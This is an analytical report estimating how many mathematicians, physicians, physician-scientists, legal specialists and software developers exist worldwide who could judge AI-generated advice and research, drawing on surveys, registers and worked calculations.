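Over the five years, the growth in awards adds 308 people, or 1.2% of the field. A one-time, permanent 2% rise would add 100. Most of the 308 would still be postdocs at the end of the period, and universities would have had to admit them long before it began.

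The field grows by 14% even if awards stay flat, because the people retiring come from classes less than half the size of today's. This probably explains much of the rapid rise in the share of adults with doctorates in rich countries. The number of specialists can also keep rising for years after doctorate production stops growing.

A small drop in the share of graduates who stay in research can cancel the effect of more awards. At 2% growth, American universities would award about 11,100 doctorates in mathematics and statistics over five years, compared with 10,500 if awards stayed flat. But if the share of new graduates who do research as a first or second activity fell from 54% to 51%, the extra doctorates would add no researchers.

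### Signs that fewer may stay

The job market for new American doctorates weakened in 2024. The share who had a definite job or postdoctoral position when they answered the graduation survey fell in every broad field of science and engineering. It fell by six percentage points in mathematics and statistics and in the physical sciences, and by five in biology, to 63%. This decline is a warning sign, but not an unusual one. The share for science and engineering as a whole was 70%, the same as in 2004, and most fields had recovered from a low between 2014 and 2016.

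The longer record for mathematics is more worrying. The number of new doctorates in mathematics and statistics almost doubled between 2004 and 2024, while the number of graduates going straight into American academic jobs other than postdoctoral positions rose only from 256 to 260. Universities hired more of the additional graduates as postdoctoral researchers, but the number of permanent posts for them to move into may not have grown much.

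Visa policy matters most in mathematics and computing. People on temporary visas earned 51% of American doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2024 and 61% of those in computer science, so a 10% fall in their numbers would cut awards by 5% to 6%. About 76% of temporary visa holders who earned doctorates in computer and mathematical sciences between 2012 and 2014 were still in the country in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026). The National Science Board reports that international enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, but a 24% drop among master's students drove the decline, and the effect on doctoral programmes is likely to be much smaller. Students who go to Canada or Germany instead remain part of the world's supply of specialists.

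Cuts to research funding could also reduce the flow of new doctorates. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy institute that opposes cuts to the science agencies, argues that such cuts would make it harder to produce and keep researchers. Federal agencies directly support only 14% of the nearly 600,000 full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health, so removing a tenth of those supported places would affect 1.4% of students. The indirect effect could be larger, because the federal government pays for 52% of university research, including the work of many postdoctoral researchers.

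Young biomedical researchers reacted to the threat of cuts before most could have felt any. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) describes how a team from Harvard, MIT and Monash University wrote to more than 13,000 American doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in March 2025. A third of the respondents who had expected an academic career six months earlier no longer did, and almost a quarter of those who had expected to stay in the United States had changed their minds. The team asked about both dates in the same questionnaire, so the results depend on memory, and people who are anxious now may remember having been more confident than they were.

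### The October 2026 survey of young mathematicians

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI itself may reduce the flow of new specialists. The survey covered 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. When asked whether their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said it had fallen. The survey ran from September 17 to October 8, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its results on October 6.

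Some respondents expected universities to cut posts if AI could do the work more cheaply. One would rather leave than do mathematics with as much AI as possible, because they had found that kind of work less enjoyable. Another thought it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because more of them would be needed to keep up with it. People with very different opinions of AI agreed that the strain on reviewing was a serious worry.

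The 266 people who answered the question were not a random sample, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 5.5 percentage points, doesn't apply. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists, word of mouth and conference group chats, and people who were worried probably had more reason to fill it in. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share of worried people would be about 44%. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against generalizing from it.

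The question also recorded only the direction of the change. Someone whose chance of staying went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who went from 90% to 10%, so the 69.9% can't be turned into a number of departures. And no earlier survey shows how many young mathematicians would have given the same answer in an ordinary autumn, when many are applying for scarce jobs.

The survey shows that at least 186 people training to be mathematicians thought they had become less likely to stay, and it records why some of them thought so. It also came out within weeks, whereas the official report on people who earned American doctorates in the year to June 2024 is dated 2026. With the same delay, the first figures for 2027 graduates would appear in 2029.

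## Physicians, medical specialists and physician-scientists

The world has about 15 million working physicians. Between 4 and 10 million are specialists, depending on the definition, and perhaps 350,000 spend more than a tenth of their working time on research. The total is fairly well established because most countries keep some count of their doctors. The research estimate is based on extrapolating American survey results to the whole world and could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

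### Fifteen million physicians

*Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026), part of the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates that 15.1 million doctors were working in 2023, with an uncertainty range of 13.1 to 18.2 million. That is 18.8 doctors for every 10,000 people. The rate is 33.7 in the most developed group of countries and 3.8 in the least developed.

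The World Health Organization (WHO) collects the official returns behind many such estimates. WHO's *Health and care workforce* (2024) puts the total number of doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists at 52 million. It estimates that medical and nursing schools produced 2.2 million graduates in 2020, one for every 19 working doctors and nurses, which implies about 42 million doctors and nurses. *Measuring the availability of human resources for health* gives the Global Burden of Disease estimate for 2019, which is almost the same, at 12.8 million physicians and 29.8 million nurses and midwives. The two estimates probably share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

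The newer study uses far more data, so the rise from 12.8 to 15.1 million does not measure four years of growth. The data are still poor for some countries. The estimate for Ukraine, for example, is 40.6 doctors per 10,000 people, with a range of 15.6 to 93.6.

Some of the 15.1 million doctors may not be practising. Surveys and censuses count only those who are working for pay or temporarily away from work. But about two-thirds of the study's data come from administrative records, where the researchers could not systematically check who was employed.

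### What a licence and a board certification attest

A medical licence is legal permission to treat patients. It shows that the holder has a recognised medical degree and has passed the examinations and completed the supervised training that the jurisdiction requires. In the United States it doesn't limit the holder to one specialty, so a licensed dermatologist may legally interpret a brain scan, although few hospitals would allow it.

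In the United States, specialty boards certify doctors who have completed several years of approved training in one field and passed an examination. In Britain and Ireland, each country's medical regulator keeps a list of recognised specialists instead. Certification is therefore much better than a licence for identifying who could check an AI system's advice on, say, a kidney transplant. Neither credential requires doctors to show that they can find the flaw in a new study.

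Medical registers, like other licensing registers, can include many people who no longer practise. *Achieving universal health coverage and sustainable development goals by 2030* projects that India will have trained 2.06 million doctors by 2030, but that deaths, retirement and emigration will reduce them to 1.51 million, of whom only 1.1 million will be working in health services. Counting everyone who ever qualified would overstate the number working by 87%.

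Brazil had 564,363 registered doctors in 2023, almost twice as many as in 2003, according to *Brazil's experiment to expand its medical workforce through private and public schools*. The study treats registered doctors as the medical workforce, so if one in ten no longer practises, its figure is about 56,000 too high.

Removing inactive doctors from a count can cause odd jumps in the total, even when it is done carefully. The usual American total leaves out doctors who are inactive or whose address is unknown. It fell from 883,650 in 2012 to 829,962 in 2013, then began rising again. The country is very unlikely to have lost about 54,000 doctors in a year, so the drop probably reflects a change in the records.

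### Specialists, and the advice they can check

The share of doctors who are specialists varies widely. WHO's African Region had 369,145 doctors in 2022, of whom 94,752 (26%) were specialists, according to *Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden*. The number of generalists had grown by 12% since 2018 and the number of specialists by only 2%. In the United States, 69% of physicians in a 2022 survey worked outside primary care.

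Ireland's figures show how much a count of specialists depends on the definition. The *Medical Workforce Report 2025-2026* (2026) from the HSE, Ireland's public health service, counts 4,962 consultants (fully trained specialists in senior hospital posts), up from 3,563 five years earlier. That is 90 per 100,000 people, about a quarter of the usual rate for doctors in high-income countries. The figure excludes specialists still in training, but it includes general paediatricians, whom most American surveys would count as primary care doctors.

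If 25% to 70% of the 15.1 million physicians are specialists, there are roughly 4 to 10 million specialists. Individual specialties can still be very small. A specialty with 1% of Ireland's consultants, for example, would have about 50 people.

Most of these specialists could judge an AI system's advice on diagnosis and treatment in their own field, because they make the same decisions every week. If a system recommended a drug that suppresses the immune system for a patient with severe arthritis, a rheumatologist would ask whether anyone had tested the patient for hepatitis B, which some of these drugs can reactivate. Judging such advice takes training and recent practice, but no research experience. AI companies that hire physicians to grade medical answers can therefore, in principle, draw on millions of people.

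### Physicians who mainly do research

A physician-scientist is a medical doctor who does research, usually as a large part of the job. Garrison and Ley (2022), in *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*, used an annual survey in which the American Medical Association asks doctors to name their major professional activity. In 2020, 12,289 of 937,035 active physicians (1.3%) named research, down from 13,557 of 869,623 (1.6%) in 2011. The number of researchers fell by 9% while the profession grew by 8%.

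The National Academy of Medicine's *Sustaining the Biomedical Workforce* records that Jennifer Kwan of Yale University gave 1.3% as the current share at a workshop in September 2025. She may have been repeating the 2020 figure.

Estimates of how far the share of physicians in research has fallen since the 1980s depend on the starting figure. A Yale-led study described in CIDRAP's *Survey* puts the share at about 4.5% in that decade, and *Intrinsic Motivation, Attitudes, and Practices of Young Physicians Regarding Scientific Research* gives 4.7%. But Garrison and Deschamps (2014), in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, found 16,743 research physicians in 1982, only 3.6% of the profession. They describe a steady decline from that year, which rules out a later rise to 4.5%. Their figure is safer to use because it comes with a headcount.

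Between 1982 and 2020 the number of research physicians fell by 27%, and the profession doubled from about 465,000. Growth in the profession explains more of the falling share. If there were still 16,743 research physicians, they would make up

16,743 / 937,035 ≈ 1.8%

of the profession today. So half of the original share would have disappeared even if nobody had left research, and the loss of about 4,500 people accounts for the rest of the fall to 1.3%. A working group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, concluded in 2014 that the number of physician-scientists had stayed constant for four decades. The American Medical Association's survey doesn't support that, although doctors who fail to answer it could make its counts too low.

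Research grants provide a rough check on the total of 12,289. Garrison and Ley report that 498 physicians won their first major NIH grant for independent research in 2010, 367 in 2015 and 559 in 2020. Those without a PhD were 46 years old on average by 2020. If each winner then does research for 20 years, these rates would sustain between 7,300 and 11,200 independent researchers. That is a little below the total, as expected, because some physicians do research with other funding or in companies.

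Counting from faculty lists would give a much larger number. The number of physicians with full-time posts at American medical schools rose by 28% between 2011 and 2020, to about 141,000. Almost all the new posts were in clinical departments, where many faculty members mainly treat patients. Physicians who named research as their main activity would make up only 9% of the physicians on these faculties, even if all of them held full-time posts there.

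### Physicians who do some research

Browne (2024), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Engaged in Research in the US*, counted a much wider group, which included every physician who reported any research time. By this definition, 14% of physicians do research. The data come from a 2022 survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), in which 5,917 practising physicians estimated how they divided a typical working week. Browne weighted the answers to match the profession by age, gender and specialty.

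Most of them do very little. Of those who did any research, 83.6% gave it 10% of their time or less, 12.8% gave it between 11% and 50%, and only 3.6% gave it more than half. The share of all physicians who give research more than a tenth of their time is therefore

14% × (12.8% + 3.6%) ≈ 2.3%

The lowest group includes doctors who answered exactly 10%, and doctors probably tend to answer in round numbers, so the share who spend *at least* 10% of their time on research is somewhat higher than the share who spend more than 10%.

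Applied to the 937,035 active physicians of 2020, the two surveys give these numbers:

| US physicians who | Share | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| do any research | 14% | 131,000 | Browne |
| give research more than a tenth of their time | 2.3% | 22,000 | Browne |
| name research as their major activity | 1.3% | 12,289 | Garrison and Ley |
| give research more than half their time | 0.5% | 4,700 | Browne |

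The figures of 1.3% and 14% can both be right because they answer different questions. An oncologist who sees patients for four and a half days a week and spends the other half-day enrolling some of them in a drug trial does research, but would name patient care as the major activity. Converting the shares into working time brings the two surveys closer together. If the physicians in each of Browne's three groups spend 5%, 30% and 75% of their time on research, the midpoints of the groups, research takes up

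11.7% × 0.05 + 1.8% × 0.30 + 0.5% × 0.75 ≈ 1.5%

of all physicians' working time. That equals about 14,000 full-time jobs, not far from the 12,289 people who mainly do research. On the same assumption, physicians who give research a tenth of their time or less supply almost 40% of the total.

Only 0.5% give research more than half their time, while 1.3% call it their major activity, and this gap is harder to explain. Research can be someone's largest activity at 40% of the week if teaching, patients and administration divide the rest. The AAMC also surveyed practising physicians, so it may have missed some who stopped seeing patients to work in a laboratory. The 0.5% is imprecise because only 29 respondents gave research more than half their time, but even the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.9%.

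### What kind of research they do

Of the physicians who did research, 84% did clinical research, which studies patients, 21% studied medical education, 17% studied health services, 15% did translational research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, and 7% did basic science. The shares add up to more than 100% because a third did several kinds. AAMC's own brief on the same survey gives a lower figure for clinical research, 79%.

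About 26% of doctors in medical specialties such as cardiology did some research, compared with 17% of surgeons and 7% of primary care doctors. More than a third of the doctors who did research had no academic affiliation, so a search of university staff lists would miss them.

Taking part in research doesn't show that a doctor can judge it. In *Physician-Scientist to Research-Engaged Physician*, a commentary on the survey, Vyas and Armstrong suggest separate names for several groups, including physicians who spend a substantial part of their time on research and those who join clinical trials to supplement their practice. A doctor who recruits patients for a trial that a drug company designed may never have had to choose a control group or defend a statistical analysis.

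A research degree doesn't reliably identify physicians who do research either. In the American survey only 9% of the physicians who did research had a PhD, and AAMC found that two-thirds of the physicians with a PhD did no research. *Motivation and determinants of research careers among physicians* followed up 240 Dutch doctors who had earned a PhD in 2008. At follow-up, only 25% spent at least a fifth of their time on research and at least a fifth on patients. Nearly three-quarters had continued to do some research, but a third of those spent 5% of their time or less on it.

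### The youngest researchers

Clinical academics are doctors whom universities employ to do research and teach alongside their work with patients. Britain had 3,105 full-time equivalents in 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to the Medical Schools Council's *Early-career clinical academic numbers fall sharply as workforce pipeline faces mounting challenges* (2026). Only 105 were under 36, down from 140 in 2024, while about 1,130 (36%) were over 55.

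A change of 35 posts in a single year could partly reflect chance, or doctors starting academic careers later. The longer trend is clearer, with clinical academics falling from 4.7% of British consultants in 2009 to 3.2% in 2025. As in the United States, growth in the rest of the profession explains much of the fall. Some specialties now have very few researchers for their size. The share is 1.2% in surgery, and in pathology it has fallen from 6.1% in 2006 to 2.2%.

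Early-career American physician-scientists often consider leaving academic medicine. *Evaluating factors impacting early career physician-scientists' decisions to continue research careers* (Farhat, Obradovic and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230 complete responses to a national survey (the National Academy of Medicine gives the number as 260). In the previous six months, 49% had considered leaving within two years. The most common reasons were burnout or unhappiness, stress, and lack of funding. Yet 65% put their chance of staying for the next five years above 75%. At least 14% therefore gave both answers, so thinking about leaving does not reliably predict who will leave.

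A later survey by a Yale-led team, which CIDRAP reports had 175 respondents, found that 58% were considering leaving. With samples this small, a difference of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. Both teams also relied on department heads to pass on the questionnaire, and unhappy researchers may have been more likely to answer it.

Doctors who leave research usually remain doctors. Someone who gives up a laboratory for a full-time clinic can still check an AI system's treatment advice, and may get better at it, but the much smaller group who can judge new research loses a member.

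The decline isn't inevitable. Ivy Ng of Singapore Health Services told the National Academy of Medicine's workshop that the share of physician-scientists there had risen from 1% to 10%, after the organisation linked its hospitals to a new medical school, created training routes for researchers and tied incentives to academic results.

### From the United States to the world

In the United States, 2.3% of physicians spend more than a tenth of their time on research, and 1.3% mainly do research. Applied to the world's 15.1 million physicians, these rates give about 350,000 and 200,000 people. Both estimates assume that American rates hold everywhere, which is unlikely. Doctors in countries with four physicians per 10,000 people are unlikely to have much time for research. In China the rate may be higher than in the United States. *Intrinsic Motivation, Attitudes, and Practices of Young Physicians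 Regarding Scientific Research* surveyed 532 young physicians at 12 hospitals in eastern China, and 40% had led a research project or been deeply involved in one. Those hospitals may not be typical of the country, and the question covered past as well as current projects.

Publication records give a much larger number than 350,000. By the method used above for biology and chemistry, the clinical medicine section of the August 2024 Stanford–Elsevier list implies 1.4 to 2.1 million active authors with at least five papers. Many are nurses, statisticians, epidemiologists or laboratory scientists, and some are doctors who mainly contributed patients to other people's trials. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that that figure of 350,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

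The claim determines which of these people should judge a piece of AI-generated research. Suppose a system analyses hospital records and concludes that an old heart drug also prevents dementia. A statistician can check the calculation, but a physician is more likely to know that doctors avoid prescribing the drug to frail patients, which would make it look protective even if it had no effect on dementia. A physician who has run such studies would know to check both the calculation and how the drug was prescribed.

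Research biologists would do most of the judging of claims about how the drug acts inside a cell, because only 0.9% of American physicians, or about 8,400 people, do any basic science. There are about 650,000 research biologists worldwide.

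## Lawyers by jurisdiction and the smaller number of legal specialists

The world probably has between 8 and 12 million licensed lawyers. Very few of them could judge any one hard legal question, because a licence, and most of the knowledge behind it, applies to a single legal system. Perhaps 500 lawyers could judge a narrow point of American tax law, and perhaps six could judge a similar point of New Zealand law. Licence counts are fairly reliable in several large countries, but the estimates of 500 and six depend on assumptions.

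### Registered lawyers in the main jurisdictions

The United States had 1,374,720 active lawyers in 2025, according to the American Bar Association (ABA) count reported in 2Civility's *U.S. Lawyer Population Grows for First Time Since 2020*. Brazil has almost as many with a much smaller population. *Perfil ADV* (2024) reports that Brazil's national bar, the OAB, had 1,370,476 lawyers on its register by October 2023, up from about 750,000 in 2012.

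India has the most lawyers. The law ministry's total of 2,013,081 advocates combines registers from different dates. LawChakra's *20 Lakh Advocates in India* breaks that total down by state and lists 400,016 advocates in Uttar Pradesh. The Siasat Daily's *Advocates with criminal records face licence suspension* gives 514,439 for the same state, probably because that count is newer. Using the newer figure would raise the national total by about 6%.

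China had 830,000 lawyers, its justice minister said in September 2025 (China Daily, 2025), up from 651,600 at the end of 2022 (Xinhua, *Chinese lawyer profession maintains rapid growth*, 2023). In under three years, China added about as many lawyers as practise in England and Wales. The number of American lawyers grew by only 5.6% in ten years (ABA Journal, *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020*, 2025), and the number in Italy fell slightly, to 228,641 (Il Sole 24 Ore).

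Lawyers in the European Union are harder to count. CCBE (2026), the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, represents more than 1 million lawyers, but across 46 countries, including some outside the EU. Council of Europe data for 2022, which Cyprus Mail (2024) reported, give an average of 180 lawyers per 100,000 people and a median of 156. For the EU's 450 million people, those rates imply 700,000 to 810,000 lawyers. This is only a rough estimate, since national rates ranged from 23 per 100,000 in Azerbaijan to 505 in Cyprus.

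The figures below for England and Wales come from *How Many Lawyers Are There in the UK?*, a summary of the regulators' numbers by the software company Clio. Those for New Zealand come from *Snapshot of the Profession 2025* (Burt and Harwood, 2025), which uses the Law Society's register.

| Jurisdiction | Lawyers | Whom the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| India | 2,013,081 | Everyone enrolled with a state bar council |
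| United States, 2025 | 1,374,720 | Active lawyers, by state of business address |
| Brazil, 2023 | 1,370,476 | Everyone on the national bar's register |
| 46 European countries, 2026 | over 1 million | Lawyers whom the CCBE's member bars represent |
| China, 2025 | 830,000 | Lawyers in private practice, and probably those in government and companies |
| England and Wales, 2024 | 175,951 | 158,295 solicitors with practising certificates and 17,656 barristers |
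| New Zealand, 2025 | 17,504 | Holders of a current practising certificate, 16,119 of them in the country |

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The largest distortion comes from people who are licensed but don't practise. England and Wales had 206,116 solicitors on the roll in September 2024, and 23% of them held no practising certificate. New Zealand avoids most of this problem because lawyers have to renew their certificates each year. In 2025, 871 lawyers (5%) had not renewed by July 1, although some may have applied late. Some registered lawyers also do other work. In Brazil, 26% of the lawyers who answered the bar's survey had another occupation.

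Some countries divide legal work among several professions. In England, solicitors mostly advise clients and prepare documents, while barristers argue in court and write opinions on difficult points, so a count of solicitors alone leaves out many of the people best able to judge hard questions. In much of continental Europe, notaries are trained jurists who draw up property transfers and company documents, but American notaries mainly witness signatures. China's justice ministry counts its 15,000 notaries separately from its lawyers.

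In-house counsel, the lawyers employed by companies and public bodies, make up 30.5% of New Zealand's profession. In France they generally don't belong to the bar, so a French count leaves out people whom a New Zealand count includes. China had 510,000 lawyers in private practice and 94,000 in government departments in 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *MOJ Announces Number of Chinese Lawyers in 2022* (2023). The Ministry of Justice's wider figure for that year is 47,600 higher than the sum of these two groups, and company lawyers probably account for much of the difference.

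Lawyers licensed in two places affect the count less. The ABA should count most lawyers once, since it assigns them to the state of their business address. Adding up national registers still counts some people twice, such as New Zealanders who also hold a licence abroad, but only 1,385 New Zealand certificate holders work overseas at all. ÖRAK's *Number of members* lists 105 established lawyers from other European countries separately from Austria's own 7,033.

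Even a good count can be revised after publication. ABA (2024) put the number of American lawyers that year at 1,322,649, but the following year's report gave the 2024 total as 1,355,963. The difference of 33,314 exceeds the growth of 18,757 that the ABA then reported for 2025. Oklahoma's total fell by 9.6% in 2024, but a year later its lawyer population was among the fastest growing. Lawyers joining and leaving the profession or the state are unlikely to explain both changes. ABA Journal's *Lawyer population 15% higher than 10 years ago, new ABA data shows* noted about an earlier survey that state authorities sometimes change their reporting standards.

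### Is there a world total?

There is no reliable count of the world's lawyers. The best-known figure, 12 million, comes from the International Bar Association (IBA, 2024). It includes judges, prosecutors and academics as well as practising lawyers, and the IBA considers an accurate count difficult, especially where people without formal legal training provide legal services.

There are some doubts about the IBA's regional figures. The IBA counts 20 million legal jobs worldwide, of which lawyers hold 12 million and paralegals and other staff the rest. Asia and Oceania have 5.4 million of the 20 million. If lawyers hold three-fifths of the jobs there, as they do worldwide, the region has 3.2 million lawyers. India and China account for 2.8 million of them, which leaves about 400,000 for the region's other two billion people. That is 20 per 100,000, lower than the rate in Azerbaijan. Either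 lawyers hold a larger share of legal jobs in Asia, or the regional figure is too low.

Extrapolating from national counts gives a range of 9 to 12 million lawyers worldwide. The United States, China, India, Brazil and the CCBE's countries have about 6.6 million lawyers between them and roughly half the world's population. The other four billion people would add 2.4 million lawyers if they had as many lawyers per person as China, and 5.6 million if they had as many as India. If 23% of the lawyers on the Indian and Brazilian registers don't practise, as with English solicitors, the lower end of the range falls to about 8 million. The IBA's figure of 12 million is at the top of the range, which is consistent with its broad definition.

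### A licence holds for one legal system

Legal expertise transfers less well between countries than expertise in mathematics or medicine. A Peruvian lawyer, for example, usually can't tell whether advice on Korean inheritance law is right. CCBE (2025) made a similar point about the EU, where lawyers are tied to national legal systems that often differ profoundly. Italy's 228,641 lawyers therefore add almost nothing to Austria's 7,033 when the question concerns an Austrian lease.

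Jurisdiction also limits the number of qualified lawyers within federal countries. Any American lawyer with the right specialty can judge a question of federal tax law, but a question about Wyoming water rights needs a specialist from among that state's lawyers, of whom only 1,726 were active in 2024. A worldwide count of lawyers is nearly useless for estimating how many could judge either question.

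Some specialists, such as those in EU competition law or international arbitration, work across borders. A New Zealand lawyer can often follow an English judgment because the two legal systems share their origins. A foreign lawyer may also notice that an argument contradicts itself, but is much less likely to know that a local court rejected the same argument last year.

### From all lawyers to one question of tax law

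Suppose an AI system advises an American business partnership on how much of a payment to a departing partner counts as ordinary income. The ABA surveys licensing bodies about headcounts, demographics and fees, according to Practice Source's *ABA Profile of the Legal Profession*, so the survey doesn't show how many people would be suitable reviewers of that advice.

Some American states certify specialists, usually requiring an exam, references and several years of practice in the field. Each of these states runs or recognises its own schemes, and many excellent specialists never apply. Patent law has a better list, because people who file patent applications for clients must register with the US Patent and Trademark Office, which generally requires technical training and an exam. But the register includes patent agents who aren't lawyers and omits lawyers who argue patent cases in court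 without filing applications.

New Zealand's register records both specialty and experience, so it can supply the missing shares. About 80% of the country's lawyers have reported their areas of practice, and around 1,000 list tax, or 7.2% of those who answered. They list 3.3 areas each on average, which suggests tax is the main field for about 30% of the lawyers who list it. A third of all New Zealand lawyers have been admitted for more than 20 years. The final step is to assume that one in twenty experienced tax lawyers knows partnership tax well.

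| Step | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| All lawyers in the count | 1,374,720 | 17,504 |
| Do some tax work (7.2%) | 98,000 | 1,250 |
| Have tax as their main field (30%) | 30,000 | 380 |
| Have over 20 years since admission (33%) | 10,000 | 130 |
| Know partnership tax well (5%, assumed) | 500 | 6 |

The American column is an illustration that assumes New Zealand's shares. Lawyers in a larger market probably specialize more. That would raise the share whose main field is tax, but it could also divide tax into more subfields and lower the last percentage. Tax lawyers may also have more or less experience than the average lawyer.

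Twenty years is a strict requirement. In New Zealand, 57% of lawyers were admitted more than ten years ago, so requiring more than ten years instead would raise the last row to about 850 and 11. Brazil's profession is younger, with 24% of lawyers registered for more than 20 years, so the 20-year requirement would exclude more people there. Years since admission also include career breaks and work in other fields.

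The calculation leaves out accountants, some of whom know partnership tax better than most lawyers do. Even doubling the result to include them would bring New Zealand's total to only about a dozen people.

### What counts as research level in law

Few practising lawyers publish research, and the usual American law degree, the Juris Doctor, is a professional qualification that requires no dissertation. The legal equivalent of frontier work is resolving a question that no court has clearly answered, such as how an old tax rule applies to a new kind of asset. Judging an answer takes knowledge of the relevant statutes and cases, the ability to notice omitted authorities, and a realistic idea of how a court would rule.

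Several groups could claim this ability. Their numbers are easier to compare than their skill, and even the numbers cover different countries.

| Group | Approximate number | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| American law professors | 6,000–10,000, assuming 30–50 full-time teachers at each of nearly 200 accredited law schools | Many know the theory better than current practice |
| American federal appeals judges | 179 judgeships, 12 of them on the court that hears most patent appeals | Most are generalists, and they can't give private advice |
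| Specialist advocates | 17,656 barristers in England and Wales; 2,080 in New Zealand | The counts include beginners and all fields of law |
| Certified specialists | Counted state by state in the United States | Certification is voluntary and missing in many fields |
| Experienced practitioners in one field | About 10,000 in American tax law, by the estimate above | No register identifies the best of them |

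Among lawyers, law professors are the most like research-level specialists in the sciences. They publish, read other people's arguments critically and often have more freedom than practising lawyers to take on outside work. A professor who has written about partnership tax for twenty years may be the best person to judge a new theory of it, but someone who advises partnerships every week is more likely to know how the tax authority treats partnership payments in practice.

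Appellate judges have the strongest claim to authority, since their rulings bind lower courts. Yet a federal appeals judge may hear an immigration case and a contract dispute on the same day, with lawyers on both sides to explain the law. Judicial ethics rules also keep sitting judges from advising on matters that might come before them, so almost none are available for oversight.

Counting judges at every level would give a much larger and less useful number. The EU had 15.7 professional judges per 100,000 people in 2024, or about 70,000 in all, according to Croatia Week's *Croatia has more judges per capita than any other EU country* (2026). Croatia had twelve times as many per person as Ireland. That gap probably reflects how the two countries organise their courts more than how many people can resolve hard questions.

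For most oversight, experienced practitioners in the relevant specialty are the best choice, with professors added when the question is new. Advocates are particularly good at finding the weak point in an argument, because opponents in court look for the weak points in theirs. Routine work needs far less expertise: most property lawyers could check an ordinary lease, and New Zealand has about 4,800 lawyers who list property as a field.

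### When competent lawyers disagree

Legal questions at this level often have no answer that every competent lawyer would accept. Appeals court judges usually sit in panels of three or more, and they sometimes reach opposite conclusions from the same documents. A single reviewer of AI legal advice can therefore reject a sound answer, or approve one that many other lawyers would consider wrong.

When a question has a right answer, adding reviewers makes the majority more accurate if each reviewer is usually right. If each has an 80% chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If each is right only 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and it takes about forty reviewers to reach 90%. Real panels gain less from extra reviewers because lawyers who learned from the same textbooks and cases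 tend to make the same mistakes.

On an unsettled question, the client mainly needs to know that lawyers disagree. Suppose the specialists are split 60 to 40. The chance that three randomly chosen reviewers all give the same answer, and so hide the split, is

0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%

With five reviewers it falls to about 9%. A hard question therefore needs three to five lawyers rather than one, so a group can handle proportionally fewer questions at once. The 500 American specialists could form 100 panels of five, while the six in New Zealand could form only one, provided that none of its members had already advised a party to the dispute.

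## Software developers and the engineers who can review expert code

About 20 million people worldwide develop software for a living. Perhaps 4 to 6 million of them have the experience to review other people's code well. About a million could review the hardest code in their own area, though that figure is barely more than a guess. Often between one and five people can judge a difficult change to a particular critical component.

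### Why the world totals range from 20 to 48 million

The market research firm SlashData gives the highest total, 48.4 million developers in the third quarter of 2025, in *Global Developer Population* (2025). Its *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) divides the total for early 2025 into 36.5 million professionals and 10.7 million amateurs. Evans Data, another research firm, puts the total at 27 million in an undated post, *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption*. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, counts only professionals, and its *Data Playground* shows 20.8 million in 2025.

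Amateurs account for less than half of the gap between SlashData's and JetBrains' counts. The other 15.7 million are people SlashData counts as professionals and JetBrains leaves out. SlashData includes anyone involved in a software project in any capacity, even people who build business applications with visual tools and may never write code. Nearly 9 million people use such tools, although many of them probably write code too.

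The firms also start from different data. SlashData combines employment statistics for the United States and the European Union with the number of accounts on GitHub, where developers store and share code, and on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It then calibrates these figures against its own recurring survey, which reaches over 10,000 developers each time. In the simplest case, if a site has 20 million users and half of all surveyed developers use it, the estimate would be 40 million developers. Duplicate and abandoned accounts would make this estimate too high, while a survey that mainly reaches people who are active online would make it too low by overstating the share of developers who have accounts.

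JetBrains estimates the number of developers from official occupation statistics. It divides a country's latest count of developers by the population to get a density, extends the trend or holds the density constant, and multiplies by the current population. For countries with no data, it uses a density near the bottom of the range for their region, so it may undercount developers there. When JetBrains tested the model on past years, the average error was 14%.

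A change of definition can move the total much further than that. JetBrains' old method gave 13.4 million professionals for 2023, and its new one gives 18.2 million. *Global Developer Population Reaches 19.6 Million in 2024* (JetBrains, 2025) attributes the change to better sources, a refined model and a wider list of occupations, which now includes testers and data scientists. The revision added 4.8 million people, more than three times the growth JetBrains estimates for the following year.

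According to its *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025), Evans Data feeds published statistics into a proprietary model and combines the results with a survey. Outsiders can't check the model.

SlashData and Evans Data sell market research, and JetBrains sells tools to the people it counts. Their customers and marketing teams want to know how many people might buy a product, and a broad definition of "developer" suits that purpose. SlashData invites readers to use its total in pitches and board presentations. *The Global Developer Population 2017* (2017), also from SlashData, is more cautious and warns that any such estimate is uncertain and depends on choices built into it.

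### What official job counts support

Official statistics fit JetBrains' total much better than SlashData's. The American figure below comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The European one is a Eurostat figure that Cyprus Mail (2026) reported.

| Area | SlashData, early 2025 | JetBrains | Official count, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
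| United States | 9.5 million, with the rest of North America | 2.9 million (2024) | 1.9 million developer and tester jobs |
| European Union | 9.5 million in Western Europe | | 10.45 million ICT specialists |
| India | 7.5 million in South Asia | 2.8 million (2025) | |
| China | 5.8 million in Greater China | 3.9 million (2024) | |

If 77% of SlashData's North American developers are professionals, the same share as worldwide, the region has 7.3 million professional developers. That is almost four times the number of American developer jobs, and Canada is far too small to account for the difference. JetBrains' figure is about 50% above the official one, mostly because it also includes other occupations, such as database administrators and statisticians.

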